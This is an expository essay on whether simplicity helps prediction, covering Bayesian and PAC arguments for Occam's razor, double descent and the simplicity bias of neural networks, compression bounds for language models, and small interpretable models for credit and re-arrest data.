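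Description-length methods look for the shortest message that would let someone else reconstruct the data. The message contains the curve's coefficients and each point's distance from the curve. A common approximation uses half of log₂ m bits for each coefficient, which is 2.2 bits here. Going from degree 3 to degree 20 shortens the description of the distances by about 12 bits but adds about 37 bits of coefficients.

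### The Bayesian razor

Bayesian statistics needs no separate penalty for complexity. A flexible model spreads its probability over many possible data sets, so it usually assigns less to the observed data than a simpler model that also fits them well. *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor* (MacKay, 2003) illustrates this effect.

Suppose the experimenter compares the cubic with a quartic, which adds a term cx⁴. Before seeing the data, the experimenter's uncertainty about c is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 25. The 21 points determine c to within about 2.4. Suppose the best-fitting value is also 2.4. At that value, the quartic gives the data about 1.65 times the probability that the cubic does. But the quartic's score is also divided by about ten, because the range of values considered plausible for c beforehand was about ten times wider than the range the data support.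 The cubic's score is therefore about six times the quartic's.

Strong evidence can overcome this penalty. If the best-fitting value of c had been 10, the better fit would have multiplied the odds for the quartic by more than 4,000. After the penalty, the odds would still have favored the quartic by about 400 to one.

*It's all in your head* (Fowlie, 2026) makes a similar comparison one measurement at a time, between a quadratic law for a falling object and a cubic law that lets the acceleration change over time. The quadratic predicts the first of four measurements 1.2 times as well as the cubic, and the second 2.9 times as well. Two measurements roughly determine the quadratic's two coefficients, so it predicts the third sharply, and about 18 times as well as the cubic. It predicts the fourth about twice as well. The product of these factors favours the quadratic by about 120 to one.

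That result depends on the prior assumption about the extra coefficient. Fowlie gave it a standard deviation of 50 m/s³, which might suit a fluttering sheet of paper. For a possible drift in the strength of gravity, a standard deviation far below 1 m/s³ would make more sense, and the data would then hardly distinguish the two laws. The Bayesian razor therefore penalises predictions that are too broad, and an extra term whose size is tightly limited in advance is barely penalised.

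For this reason, some Bayesians see little need to remove terms. The statistician Andrew Gelman writes in *David MacKay and Occam's Razor* (2011) that once he has set up a model, he would like to keep all of it, perhaps shrinking some coefficients towards zero.

### What the theory justifies

These calculations do not assume that the world is simple, but it is less clear whether they justify a preference for simplicity. Sterkenburg argued in 2025 that they do, as a means to an end. A modeller who wants a guarantee that training error is a good guide to error on new data, and that the chosen model is close to the best in its class, has to use a class of limited capacity. The modeller therefore has a reason to keep the class as simple as their knowledge of the subject allows. Without that qualification, the simplest choice would be a class containing a single model, which leaves nothing to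 learn.

The condition can also make the argument useless, because someone who knows little about a subject may be unable to rule out enough models to get a meaningful guarantee. In 2026 Sterkenburg extended the argument to structural risk minimization, which allows a very large class of models if the modeller divides it into an ordered series of simpler classes.

One objection is that this is circular, since the guarantee is better when the best model lies early in the series. The philosopher John Norton has argued that appeals to simplicity merely stand in for background facts about the subject. Sterkenburg replies that the possible gain is much larger than the possible loss. For example, suppose there are 100 nested classes with VC dimensions from 1 to 100, with equal weights and 95% confidence. By the formula above, if the best model lies in the 25th class, the margin is a little over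 half as wide as the margin for the whole collection. If it lies in the 100th, the margin is only about 2% wider than the one for the whole collection.

In the unlucky case the modeller will also probably notice, because the method will choose a model that has a high training error or comes late in the series. This seems a good answer to the charge of circularity, though Sterkenburg acknowledges a gap in the argument. He proves that minimising the training error alone can't provide this kind of guarantee for a class of infinite VC dimension, but he has no proof that every method that does provide it must trade fit for simplicity.

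Another objection is that the guarantees come from having few models, and choosing simple models is only one way to keep the number small. Herrmann raises this objection in *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* against a 1987 theorem by Anselm Blumer and colleagues. They showed that an algorithm that always finds a fairly short rule consistent with the data will probably predict well, given enough examples. Herrmann proves a matching theorem for an "anti-Occam" algorithm that considers only the most complex rules. He argues that if the original theorem justified preferring simple rules, his own would justify preferring complex ones.

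The formula for finite classes supports him, since N is only the number of rules. Shalizi gives an extreme example in *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs*. He numbers all possible rules in order and keeps only those numbered m^(m^m), where m is a prime no larger than the number of examples. With 1,000 examples, that leaves 168 rules. The one for m = 5 has a number 2,185 digits long, so most of these rules are enormous programs. Yet the chance that any of them with an expected error of 1% or more would classify all 1,000 examples correctly is at most 168 × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. Any 168 rules chosen before seeing the data would give the same bound, even if none had a short description, so the bound doesn't depend on the fact that "rule number 5^(5^5)" is a short description.

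Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that Herrmann's algorithm isn't well defined in general. A rule can have infinitely many representations of ever greater length, so there may be no most complex representation to start from. They also point out that a small class helps only if it contains the right rule or a close approximation to it. A modeller who starts with the shortest rules can keep raising the limit on length until the class includes the right rule, without knowing anything about that rule in advance. Shalizi sympathises with much of the reply but thinks that Herrmann's algorithms are well defined and that they depend on the choice of representation just as the original ones do.

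The reply identifies a practical advantage of starting with short rules, but that advantage is no reason to think short rules are more likely to be true. Keinath-Esmail and Louis agree with Herrmann that the theorem provides no such reason either. They add that any other ordering with a natural starting point could in principle provide the same advantage.

The economist Charles Manski doubts that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, Manski (2026) writes that he knows of no serious foundation for this idea, however one defines simplicity. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (Dominitz and Manski, 2025) observes that simple and complex things coexist throughout nature, as when molecules combine to form cells and animals. Manski also asks why scientists must choose one hypothesis when they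 could report what every plausible hypothesis consistent with the data predicts.

Manski's doubt doesn't conflict with Sterkenburg's argument, because Sterkenburg doesn't claim that the truth is simple, and neither does anyone else in this exchange. The participants disagree mainly about whether a good strategy for learning from limited data counts as a justification of Occam's razor.

### An early test with decision trees

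The theory compares classes of models, but people often use the razor to choose between two particular models that fit the data equally well. Domingos rejected this version of the razor, and Murphy and Pazzani (1994) had already tested it directly in *Exploring the Decision Forest*. They used a massively parallel computer to build every decision tree that classified all the training examples correctly, then compared the trees' errors on examples held back for testing.

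In their main experiment there were five yes-or-no features, and the right answer was "yes" if three particular features were all true or if the other two both were. That gives 32 possible cases, of which 20 served for training and 12 for testing. The smallest tree that gets every case right asks eight questions. Over 1,000 random choices of training cases, the best size to pick depended on the size of the smallest tree that fitted:

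| Questions in the smallest fitting tree | Size most likely to predict best | Trials | Trials in which the smallest tree was below that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 49 | 0 |
| 3 to 5 | 5 | 668 | 317 |
| 6 to 8 | 8 | 283 | 282 |

In 599 of the 1,000 trials, the best choice was a tree somewhat larger than the smallest one that fitted the data. When the smallest tree had six questions, a randomly chosen tree with eight was more accurate 56% of the time and equally accurate 21% of the time.

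This is evidence against always choosing the smallest tree, but not against a milder preference for small ones. Among trees with 7 to 16 questions, the average error rose with every added question. Always choosing the smallest tree also worked better than always choosing one a fixed number of questions larger. When the right answer depended on only one or two features, the smallest trees were the most accurate.

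Murphy and Pazzani concluded that the best policy depends on which concepts a learner is likely to encounter, and that a learner with no information about this should still prefer simpler trees. Their experiments had to be tiny because the number of possible trees grows so quickly. Esmeir and Markovitch later found more support for Occam's razor on real-world datasets.

Murphy and Pazzani also noticed that the error began to fall again among the very largest trees. They suggested that this might be a side effect of requiring every question to divide the training examples. Polynomials can show a similar reversal, and one of degree 1,000 can predict well if it is fitted in a suitable way.

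## Neural networks with more parameters than data

The classical guarantees apply only to a class of models that can't fit every possible set of labels. Networks that recognise images often violate this condition but still predict well. A typical one is overparameterized, meaning it has more adjustable parameters than training examples.

In a 2017 experiment that Sterkenburg and colleagues discuss at length, Zhang and colleagues showed how completely the condition fails. They replaced the training labels in a standard set of photographs with random ones, so that a frog might be labelled a truck and there was no pattern left to learn. Ordinary networks still fitted the random labels almost perfectly, though they were useless on new images. When trained on the real labels, the same networks also fitted the training data almost perfectly, but they did well on new images.

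The networks' effective capacity is not low, because they could not have fitted random labels if training could reach only a few of the functions they can represent. When Zhang and colleagues switched off three common forms of regularization (adjustments that discourage complex models), the networks became only slightly less accurate.

A model interpolates if it fits every training example exactly, and researchers call the interpolation benign if the model still predicts well. With noisy data, a small generalization gap (the difference between test error and training error) can't explain benign interpolation. If 15% of labels are wrong at random, every model has an expected error of at least 15% on new labels with the same noise. An interpolating model has zero training error, so its expected gap is at least 15 percentage points however much data it has.

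### Double descent

*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) fits polynomials of degree 1, 3 and 20 to noisy points from a cubic, as in the earlier example, and adds one of degree 1,000. The polynomials of degree 20 and 1,000 both pass through every point, but only the second stays close to the true curve.

In double descent, error on new data falls, rises to a peak and falls again as models grow. The peak comes near the interpolation threshold, where a model has just enough parameters to fit the training data. At the threshold, for example, only one polynomial of the given degree passes through all the points, even if it swings widely between them. Above the threshold infinitely many do, and the fitting method determines which one is used.

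The peak in error can be very large even when the data have no noise. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fitted polynomials of degree 0 to 100 to 51 evenly spaced points from a smooth step, tanh(10x). At degree 50, the largest error between −1 and 1 was over ten million. The error fell steeply between degrees 50 and 58, but the high-degree fits were still not very close. Trefethen notes that methods designed for such a simple problem do better.

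Nakkiran and colleagues found the same pattern in ResNet18, an image-recognition network, when they varied the width of its layers. They trained it on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes, with 15% of the labels made wrong. The error on test images peaked at the widths that were just large enough to fit the training images. Without the wrong labels, the peak was much smaller. More data can also change the size at which a network just fits its training set. For translation networks of intermediate size, training on 4.5 times as many examples made the translations worse.

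*Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) gives figures for the second descent but not for the peak. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, test accuracy rose from 95.4% at the threshold to 96.9% in a network 93 times overparameterized. On CIFAR-10, it rose from about 27.6% near the threshold to 72.0% in the largest network.

Much of the peak seems to come from errors that differ between fitted networks. *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (2026) trained networks of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Single networks showed the usual peak in test loss, but averaging the predictions of eight sampled networks removed it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) likewise attributes double descent largely to variance, which is how much a fitted model changes with its particular training data. It also warns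 that double descent does not mean larger models always predict better. The review *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) says there is still no complete theory of double descent for deep networks.

### Why a curve with 2,001 parameters can be smooth

The mathematics is much clearer for linear models, which add up fixed functions with adjustable weights. Like networks, they usually learn by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the weights a little in the direction that most reduces the training error. If all the weights start at zero, gradient descent in a linear model never changes them in a direction that has no effect on the training predictions. It therefore ends at the minimum-norm solution, the one with the smallest sum of squared weights among all the solutions that fit the training data.

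Suppose a quantity varies around a circle as 10 cos x, and an experimenter measures it at 21 evenly spaced angles with a noise variance of 1. The model is a weighted sum of a constant and the sines and cosines of every whole-number frequency up to 1,000, so it has 2,001 weights. The 95 waves cos x, cos 20x, cos 22x, cos 41x and so on have the same values at the 21 measured angles. The data therefore fix only the total height c of these waves, and the minimum-norm rule determines how it is divided among them.

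Let each wave have a fixed scale a, by which the model multiplies it before applying the weight w. Its height is then a·w. The smallest sum of squared weights that makes the heights add up to c gives wave k

height of wave k = c · aₖ² / (sum of a² over all 95 waves)

If all the scales are equal, the true wave gets only 1/95 of the height, and the curve has a narrow spike at each measured angle and stays close to zero in between. If the scale is 1 for frequencies up to 3 and 0.02 for higher ones, the true wave gets 1/(1 + 94 × 0.0004), or about 96%. Most of the noise varies too fast for the low frequencies to match, so the model divides it among many high ones. Together, these high frequencies form small spikes that pass through the noisy points and almost vanish between them.

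The following table gives the average squared distance between the fitted curve and the true one:

| Model | Weights | Fits all 21 points | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequencies up to 3 | 7 | no | 0.33 |
| Frequencies up to 10 | 21 | yes | 1.00 |
| Up to 1,000, equal scales | 2,001 | yes | 49.5 |
| Up to 1,000, high frequencies scaled down | 2,001 | yes | 0.38 |

With suitable scales, the model with 2,001 weights is nearly as accurate as the one with seven and much more accurate than the one with 21, which is exactly at the interpolation threshold. The 2,001-weight model is useless if the scales are unsuitable. Extra parameters can absorb the noise harmlessly, but only if the scales already favour the frequencies that carry the signal.

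The degree-1,000 fit also depends on how the polynomials it is built from are scaled. Nakkiran and colleagues used Legendre polynomials, a standard set whose members get smaller as the degree rises. The degree-1,000 member is about 1/45 the size of the constant, so the minimum-norm rule favours low degrees. A reader of their post rescaled the polynomials to equal size and found that the high-degree curve then grossly overfitted the data. Nakkiran and colleagues agreed that the choice of scales is important, but noted that the rescaled curve was still fairly smooth apart from narrow spikes, and far better than the degree-20 curve.

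A modeller can also build in this preference on purpose. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) fitted polynomials of degree 15 with a penalty on each coefficient that grew with its degree. On three test problems, at every sample size, the penalized polynomials did at least as well as polynomials of degree 2 or 15 without the penalty. Wilson calls this a soft inductive bias because it discourages complex solutions without excluding them.

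### Random weights tend to give simple functions

Nobody chooses scales like these for a deep network, so any preference for simple functions has to come from its design or training. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) measured this preference on a problem small enough to analyse closely.

They used Boolean functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. Such a function gives a yes or no for each of the 2⁷ = 128 input combinations, so a string of 128 bits describes it completely. There are 2¹²⁸ of these functions, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸. The network had ten layers of 40 units, with more than 13,000 weights, and could represent all of these functions.

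Mingard and colleagues calculated a function's complexity by applying a Lempel–Ziv measure to its 128-bit string. Such measures, which are related to file-compression methods, count the new patterns that appear as one reads along the string, so a repetitive string scores lower than a random-looking one. The score is a practical substitute for Kolmogorov complexity, which no program can compute in general.

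They then set the weights at random 100 million times, without any training, and recorded which function the network computed each time. The probability that random weights produce a function f is its prior probability, P(f). If all functions were equally likely, each would have a probability of about 3 × 10⁻³⁹. Instead, the probability fell roughly exponentially with complexity K:

P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

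where a and b are constants.

How fast the probability falls with complexity matters because there are so many complex functions. Each additional bit of complexity roughly doubles the number of functions. If it also halves the probability of each one, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to produce a function at each level of complexity. If the probability falls only by a factor of 2^0.8 per bit, functions with 100 more bits of complexity are together about a million times more likely than those at the simpler level. Almost every function that fits the training data by chance will then be complex.

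Mingard and colleagues adjusted this preference by changing the spread of the random weights. In a network whose units use the tanh function, small weights keep similar inputs similar from layer to layer, which physicists call the ordered regime. Large weights amplify small differences until similar inputs give unrelated outputs, which is the chaotic regime. With a spread of 1, the network was about equally likely to produce a function at any level of complexity. With a spread of 8, well into the chaotic regime, the simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times as probable as the average function, but the network mostly produced complex functions because there were so many more of them.

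The researchers next trained both versions on 64 of the 128 input combinations until each got all 64 right, then tested them on the other 64. About 1.8 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set. A learner that picks one at random will be wrong on about half of the test cases.

On simple targets, the network with a spread of 1 made far fewer errors than the one with a spread of 8. Both did badly on very complex targets. Over 1,000 random starting points, the first network most often learned a function simpler than the target, while the second typically learned a more complex one.

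Another experiment compared this built-in preference with an explicit limit. Using 100 training cases, the researchers discarded every learned function above a chosen complexity. The error was lowest when the limit equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the limit further, the error of the random learner grew in proportion, as classical theory predicts for a growing class of functions. The error of the network with a spread of 1 hardly changed, because it rarely learned the complex functions that the higher limit allowed.

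The preference for simple functions seems to come mainly from the network's design and starting weights, not from gradient descent. Mingard and colleagues combined the prior probability of each level of complexity with the chance that the best functions at that level would fit the training cases. The result closely matched the functions that trained networks found. Wilson cites a more direct test, in which researchers drew weights at random until a network happened to fit its training data. These networks predicted about as well as trained ones.

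In the published *Peer Review File*, one referee objected that nobody uses a network like this on seven inputs. The researchers replied that they had got very similar results in the limit of infinitely wide networks. They also trained networks on 1,000 digits from MNIST and 5,000 images from CIFAR-10, where a larger spread or more layers again increased the error. On MNIST, the simpler network's advantage shrank when they corrupted a quarter or half of the labels. These problems were too large for the full calculation, so the argument that the same mechanism applies to them rests on the similar results.

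The experiment shows that a model with many parameters can compute a simple function. At 32 bits each, the network's 13,000 weights take up more than 400,000 bits, yet 128 bits are enough to write down any function it can compute. The size of a successful network is therefore weak evidence for Linehan's claim that good theories of complex systems must be vast.

A preference for simple functions helps only when the target is fairly simple. The two networks and the random learner would do equally badly on average across all 2¹²⁸ possible targets. Networks therefore work on photographs partly because of what photographs are like.

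### Whether simplicity explains the success

Sterkenburg and colleagues argue that explanations of this kind are incomplete. The classical theorem concerns the simplicity of a whole class of models, while the newer accounts rely on the simplicity of the single model that training produces, such as a low norm or a short description. The researchers know of no comparable theorem linking any such property to good predictions. In their view, calling the property "simplicity" makes a substantial assumption about the problem look like an application of Occam's razor.

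The circle example supports them on one point. Both models with 2,001 weights followed the minimum-norm rule, but their errors differed by a factor of more than 100. A low norm means little until someone has chosen the scales, and choosing them well depends on knowing something about the signal.

Wilson argues that suitable theorems have existed for decades. The simplest extends the earlier calculation for N rules. There, each rule got an equal share of the permitted chance of failure, δ. Here, the modeller gives each possible model h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most one, and divides δ in proportion. With probability at least 1 − δ, every model on the list then satisfies

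expected error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m)

where m is the number of training examples. If shorter descriptions get larger weights, a model that takes C bits to write down has a ln(1/P(h)) of roughly C × 0.69. A network with billions of parameters can therefore have a good guarantee, provided that it compresses to a small file and fits the training data well.

PAC-Bayes bounds are similar but apply to a distribution over models instead of a single one. If many neighbouring settings of the weights work equally well, we don't need to specify one exactly, so describing the model takes fewer bits. Wilson reports that one such bound guarantees, with at least 95% probability, that a model with millions of parameters has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10.

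These theorems assume that the training examples and the new ones are independent draws from the same source, that the loss has a limited range, and that the modeller fixed the weights P(h) before seeing the training data.

These bounds require severe compression. With 50,000 training images and 95% confidence, the formula above gives a margin of ten percentage points only if the model fits in about 1,400 bits, or less than 180 bytes. Published bounds use sharper formulas but still depend on heavy compression.

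Unlike capacity, the formula distinguishes real labels from random ones. A network that has memorized 50,000 random labels in ten classes must contain about 166,000 bits of information about them. The margin then exceeds 100 percentage points, so the formula guarantees nothing, which is correct for random labels.

The compression bound is much less informative about a network that fits noisy labels exactly. If 20% of the 50,000 labels are wrong, with all the wrong classes equally likely, the network has to contain at least 68,000 bits about the mistakes. The bound then can't guarantee an error below about 69%, even if the network's actual error is close to the unavoidable 20%. This kind of bound therefore explains why a compressible network predicts well, but leaves much of benign interpolation on noisy data unexplained.

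Sterkenburg and colleagues reply in a footnote that these bounds are tight only if the models that fit the data are compressible, which depends on the problem. The researchers who proved the CIFAR-10 bound attribute its tightness to the large amount of structure in real datasets.

The claim that no theorem connects a single model's simplicity to its predictions seems too strong. A model with low training error that fits in a small file, under a code chosen in advance, does have a guarantee about its predictions. But the theorem works equally well with any other code chosen in advance, even one that gives the shortest names to Shalizi's enormous programs. It therefore can't explain why real photographs allow a network to be both accurate and compressible under an ordinary code, which is the gap Sterkenburg and colleagues describe.

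They consider several ways to fill it. The boldest is to assume that the world is simple, but they think this is too strong an assumption to explain much. Alternatively, the way people collect and organise data may leave simple patterns for a network to find. A more modest approach is to look for the structure in each domain separately. Batterman and Woodward, for example, point to regular statistical patterns in natural images. Teney and colleagues argue that the simplicity bias of standard networks suits image classification but not tables of data. This piecemeal approach seems the most promising because researchers can test its claims.

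### How far a trained network can shrink

Compression is also a practical way to test how large a network must be to achieve its accuracy. Pruning removes parameters, distillation trains a smaller network to imitate the larger one, and quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. If the smaller version is just as accurate, as in the distillation work that Dubova and colleagues cite, the original was larger than it needed to be. If it is less accurate, the original size may have been necessary, or the compression method may have been poor.

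*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (2023) gave the first meaningful guarantees of how well such models generalize, but only with extreme compression. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues write in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) that the method shrank the models more than 100-fold and severely reduced their performance. *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), which counted each token (a word or piece of a word) as a data point instead of each document, needed less compression. It obtained guarantees for LLaMA2 models using only quantization, rounding each parameter to two bits.

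Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues studied the Pythia language models, which have 70 million to 12 billion parameters. They used versions trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, roughly the ratio that makes the best use of a fixed computing budget. These models have fewer parameters than training tokens, though language models typically have hundreds of times more parameters than training documents.

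In a typical case they work through, storing each parameter in three bits instead of the usual 16 raises the loss by about 0.1 nats per token. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) This lowers the probability the model gives to the actual next token by about 10% on average. Their bound then guarantees that the loss on new tokens is at most about 1.8 nats above the training loss of around 2 nats. The bound is far from tight, but it is informative, because random guessing would give a loss of about 11 nats.

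The larger models also lost less accuracy from rounding. Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues argue that the information a model absorbs grows more slowly than its number of parameters, so each parameter of a larger model holds less information. Wilson makes the stronger claim that larger networks can take less total memory after training than smaller ones. He calls the reason an open question but suggests that simple solutions make up a greater share of the possible weight settings in a larger network.

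Rounding a network's parameters doesn't give the shortest description of what it computes. At two bits each, the 13,000 weights of the Boolean network would still take about 26,000 bits, some 200 times as many as are needed to describe the function. Nobody has a comparable minimum for a language model.

A text's total description length can nevertheless be shorter with a large language model than without one, even counting the bits needed to store the model. At three bits per parameter and 20 training tokens per parameter, storing the model takes 0.15 bits per token of training text. Encoding the text with the model takes about 3 more bits per token, compared with 15.6 bits per token if all 50,000 tokens in the vocabulary are treated as equally likely. The 12-billion-parameter model still takes up 36 billion bits at this precision, and these results don't show whether a much shorter model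 could predict the text as well.

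## Re-arrest and life outcomes: noisy records where small models compete

Small models predict outcomes about as well as large ones from many records about people, such as court files and loan applications, although nobody has found a small model that predicts text as well as a large language model does. The records about people are usually tables, with a row for each person and a column for each fact. They are also noisy, meaning that two people with identical rows often have different outcomes.

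Breiman (2001) argued in *Statistical Modeling* that the most accurate predictors are generally not the simple ones, and called this the Occam dilemma. His main evidence was a comparison of single decision trees with random forests. A random forest is a set of perhaps 100 trees grown on the same data with some randomness. For instance, each question in a tree may have to use one of a few randomly picked variables. The trees then vote on each new case.

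Breiman measured the errors of both methods on held-back cases from ten datasets. These seven show the range:

| Dataset | Error of a single tree (%) | Error of a forest (%) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3 | 24.2 | 4% |
| Glass fragments | 30.4 | 22.0 | 28% |
| Satellite images | 14.8 | 8.6 | 42% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9 | 2.9 | 51% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1 | 6.2 | 64% |
| Letters | 12.4 | 3.4 | 73% |
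| Space shuttle | 0.062 | 0.007 | 89% |

The forest was more accurate than the single tree on all ten datasets. On the shuttle data it made one mistake in 14,500 test cases, while the single tree made nine. It helped least on the diabetes data, where it was still wrong about a quarter of the time. Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and he gave forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction.

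### Rudin's reply

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that Breiman compared his complex models with the wrong simple ones. The simple models were decision trees built by CART, his own program from 1984. Rudin (2025) points out in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that CART picks its questions by rules of thumb and never checks whether another tree of the same size would fit better overall. A small CART tree may therefore be less accurate than the best tree of its size. Searching for the best tree was infeasible in 1984 but now often takes seconds or minutes.

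Breiman's other simple models were linear. In a linear model, each extra year of age changes the score by the same amount, but the risk of re-arrest falls with age and then levels off. A generalized additive model can follow that pattern because it has a separate curve for each variable and adds up the results. Rudin counts a model as simple if it fits on an index card or a sheet of paper, as many additive models and optimized trees do.

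Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac, had already reported a counterexample in his comment on Breiman's paper. He found that all his models with between 27 and 36 characteristics did equally well on test data, and his scorecard slightly outperformed a colleague's neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman replied that this was an exception, but Rudin thinks it is the norm for noisy tabular data.

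Newer credit data from the same company support Rudin. The task is to predict from 23 facts about a person's credit history whether they will default on a loan. The company released the data for a competition to explain black-box models, whose organizers thought that no interpretable model would be accurate enough. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, report these accuracies:

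| Model | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random forest | 69.7% |
| Eight-layer neural network | 72.2% |
| Boosted trees (each new tree corrects the errors of earlier ones) | 72.3% |
| Logistic regression | 73.1% |
| Two-layer additive risk model | 73.8% |
| One optimized tree with seven leaves | about 72% |
| Additive model with 11 features | about 72% |

The figures vary by about two percentage points between test sets, so the exact order means little. But the complex models had no visible advantage, and the random forest, a method Breiman rated A+ for prediction, came last.

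### How noise could make room for a small model

Breiman himself supplied the main idea of Rudin's reply. He called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give conflicting accounts of the same crime. For example, 30 variables give about 140,000 possible five-variable linear regressions, and Breiman observed that many of them usually have an error within 1% of the lowest.

Breiman distrusted conclusions about which variables matter, because many different models can be almost equally good. On the credit data, boosted trees rely most on an outside estimate of the person's risk. Logistic regression relies most on the share of available credit the person has used, which the two-layer additive model hardly uses. Rudin is more hopeful, because if many different models are almost equally good, some of them are likely to be small.

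The Rashomon set of a model class contains every model whose error is within a chosen margin of the lowest in the class. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that noise tends to make this set a larger share of the class.

Suppose a rule misclassifies 10% of people, and someone then flips 20% of the labels at random. The rule's error rises to 26%. The error measured on a sample of 1,000 people also becomes less reliable, with its standard deviation rising from 0.95 to 1.39 percentage points. The noise also brings the error rates of different rules closer together. A second rule's error would rise from 15% to 29%, so the difference between the two rules would shrink from five points to three.

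Less reliable measurements make overfitting easier. An analyst who tests models on held-out data will notice the overfitting and switch to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and choosing the depth of CART trees by cross-validation, which tests each depth on parts of the data left out of the fitting. The best depth fell as the noise increased.

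Good models then make up a larger share of the simpler class. Allowing deeper trees adds bad trees faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this for trees under certain conditions, such as having enough uninformative features, and found the same pattern in calculations for trees and linear models on 19 datasets. Even when they kept the class fixed, adding noise to 12 datasets usually increased the number of trees in the Rashomon set.

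The last step is a geometric argument from *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes* (Semenova, Rudin and Parr, 2019). The argument treats each model as a point, with models that make similar predictions close together. It assumes that there is a simple model within a distance δ of every good complex one, and that a small change in a model's predictions makes only a small change in its error. If ten balls of radius δ, each centered on a good model, fit inside the Rashomon set without overlapping, then each contains a different simple model, so the set contains at least ten.

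This argument depends mostly on the assumption that simple models are close to complex ones. If every good model has a simple one close to it, then so does the best model, and that simple model's error can't be much higher, even if good models are rare. A large Rashomon set helps because the simple model can then be further from the best one and still be accurate enough.

Closeness isn't guaranteed either. The 2019 paper lists a general result about approximating a smooth function by dividing the input space into N pieces and predicting a constant in each. The guaranteed error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), where d is the number of variables. With ten variables, halving the guaranteed error takes 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many pieces. Real tables may be much easier than this worst case, perhaps because only a few variables matter, but the theorem assumes such facts about the data and doesn't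 prove them.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mainly on experiments. Rudin also limits the claim about small models to noisy problems. Large neural networks have proved superior on problems where the answer is fixed, such as whether a photograph contains a chair.

Rudin puts language in the same noiseless group, which seems wrong for next-word prediction. Many words can follow the same passage, so the task has a large irreducible error, yet large language models still predict far better than small ones. So noise alone doesn't make small models competitive. The relationship between the inputs and the outcome must also be simple enough for a small model to capture.

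### Predicting re-arrest

Records of criminal defendants seem to meet both conditions. Courts in the United States have used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. *The Accuracy, Fairness, and Limits of Predicting Recidivism* (Dressel and Farid, 2018) compared COMPAS, which has 137 features, to a linear model that used only the defendant's age and number of previous convictions. The two performed almost equally well. Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018) gives the small model's accuracy as 67%.

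Dressel and Farid also found that people with little or no expertise in criminal justice did as well as COMPAS. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* describes a later experiment on the same data with similar results. Participants who learned after each case whether they had been right reached 64% accuracy, compared with 65% for COMPAS and 68% for the researchers' own logistic regression.

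A still simpler kind of model is a rule list, in which the first rule that applies gives the answer. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, give this one for predicting whether a defendant in Broward County, Florida, will offend again within two years:

1. If the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, predict yes.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict yes.
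3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict yes.
4. Otherwise, predict no.

Their program, CORELS, builds such lists from a fixed stock of conditions. It scores each list by its training error plus a penalty for every rule. For each unfinished list, it calculates a score that no completion could beat. If that score is worse than that of the best finished list so far, CORELS discards the unfinished list and all its completions. It generally finds the best list in seconds and takes about ten minutes to prove that no other list of this kind scores better on the training data.

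On new cases, the lists were right 66.5% of the time and COMPAS 66.0%. This is weaker evidence about complexity than it looks, because the COMPAS formula is secret and, as *Psychological AI* (Gigerenzer, 2023) points out, nobody outside the company knows whether it is an ordinary linear regression. Angelino and colleagues also report that their lists match random forests, which are certainly complex.

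Anyone can check a list this short for mistakes. For example, this list predicts that a woman of 22 with three prior offences will offend again but a woman of 19 with the same record will not. That looks like an accident of the search, since the risk of re-arrest generally falls with age. Rudin and colleagues write that "understandable models have understandable flaws", and recommend programs that find all the good small models instead of just one. One such program found the 1,365 best small trees for the Broward County data, and a user could choose one without an obvious flaw.

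A larger study concerned whether defendants would turn up for court. Gigerenzer describes how researchers used 165,000 cases, each with 64 features, to build a scorecard. They selected the most useful features, fitted a regression and rounded its weights to small whole numbers. Only two features remained:

| Age | Points | Previous failures to appear | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 to 20 | 3 | none | 0 |
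| 21 to 30 | 2 | one | 2 |
| 31 to 50 | 1 | two or more | 3 |
| over 50 | 0 | | |

With a threshold of 3.5 points, a 25-year-old with no missed hearings scores 2 and is released before trial, while one with a single missed hearing scores 4 and is detained. The scorecard matched complex models that used all 64 features. This is stronger evidence than the Broward County results because, with so many cases, the complex models had a much better chance of finding subtle patterns.

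In these studies, complexity brought little or no benefit with the data and methods available. None of them shows that the small models reach the irreducible error, because the large models they matched might also fall short of it, and a better method might predict more accurately from the same variables.

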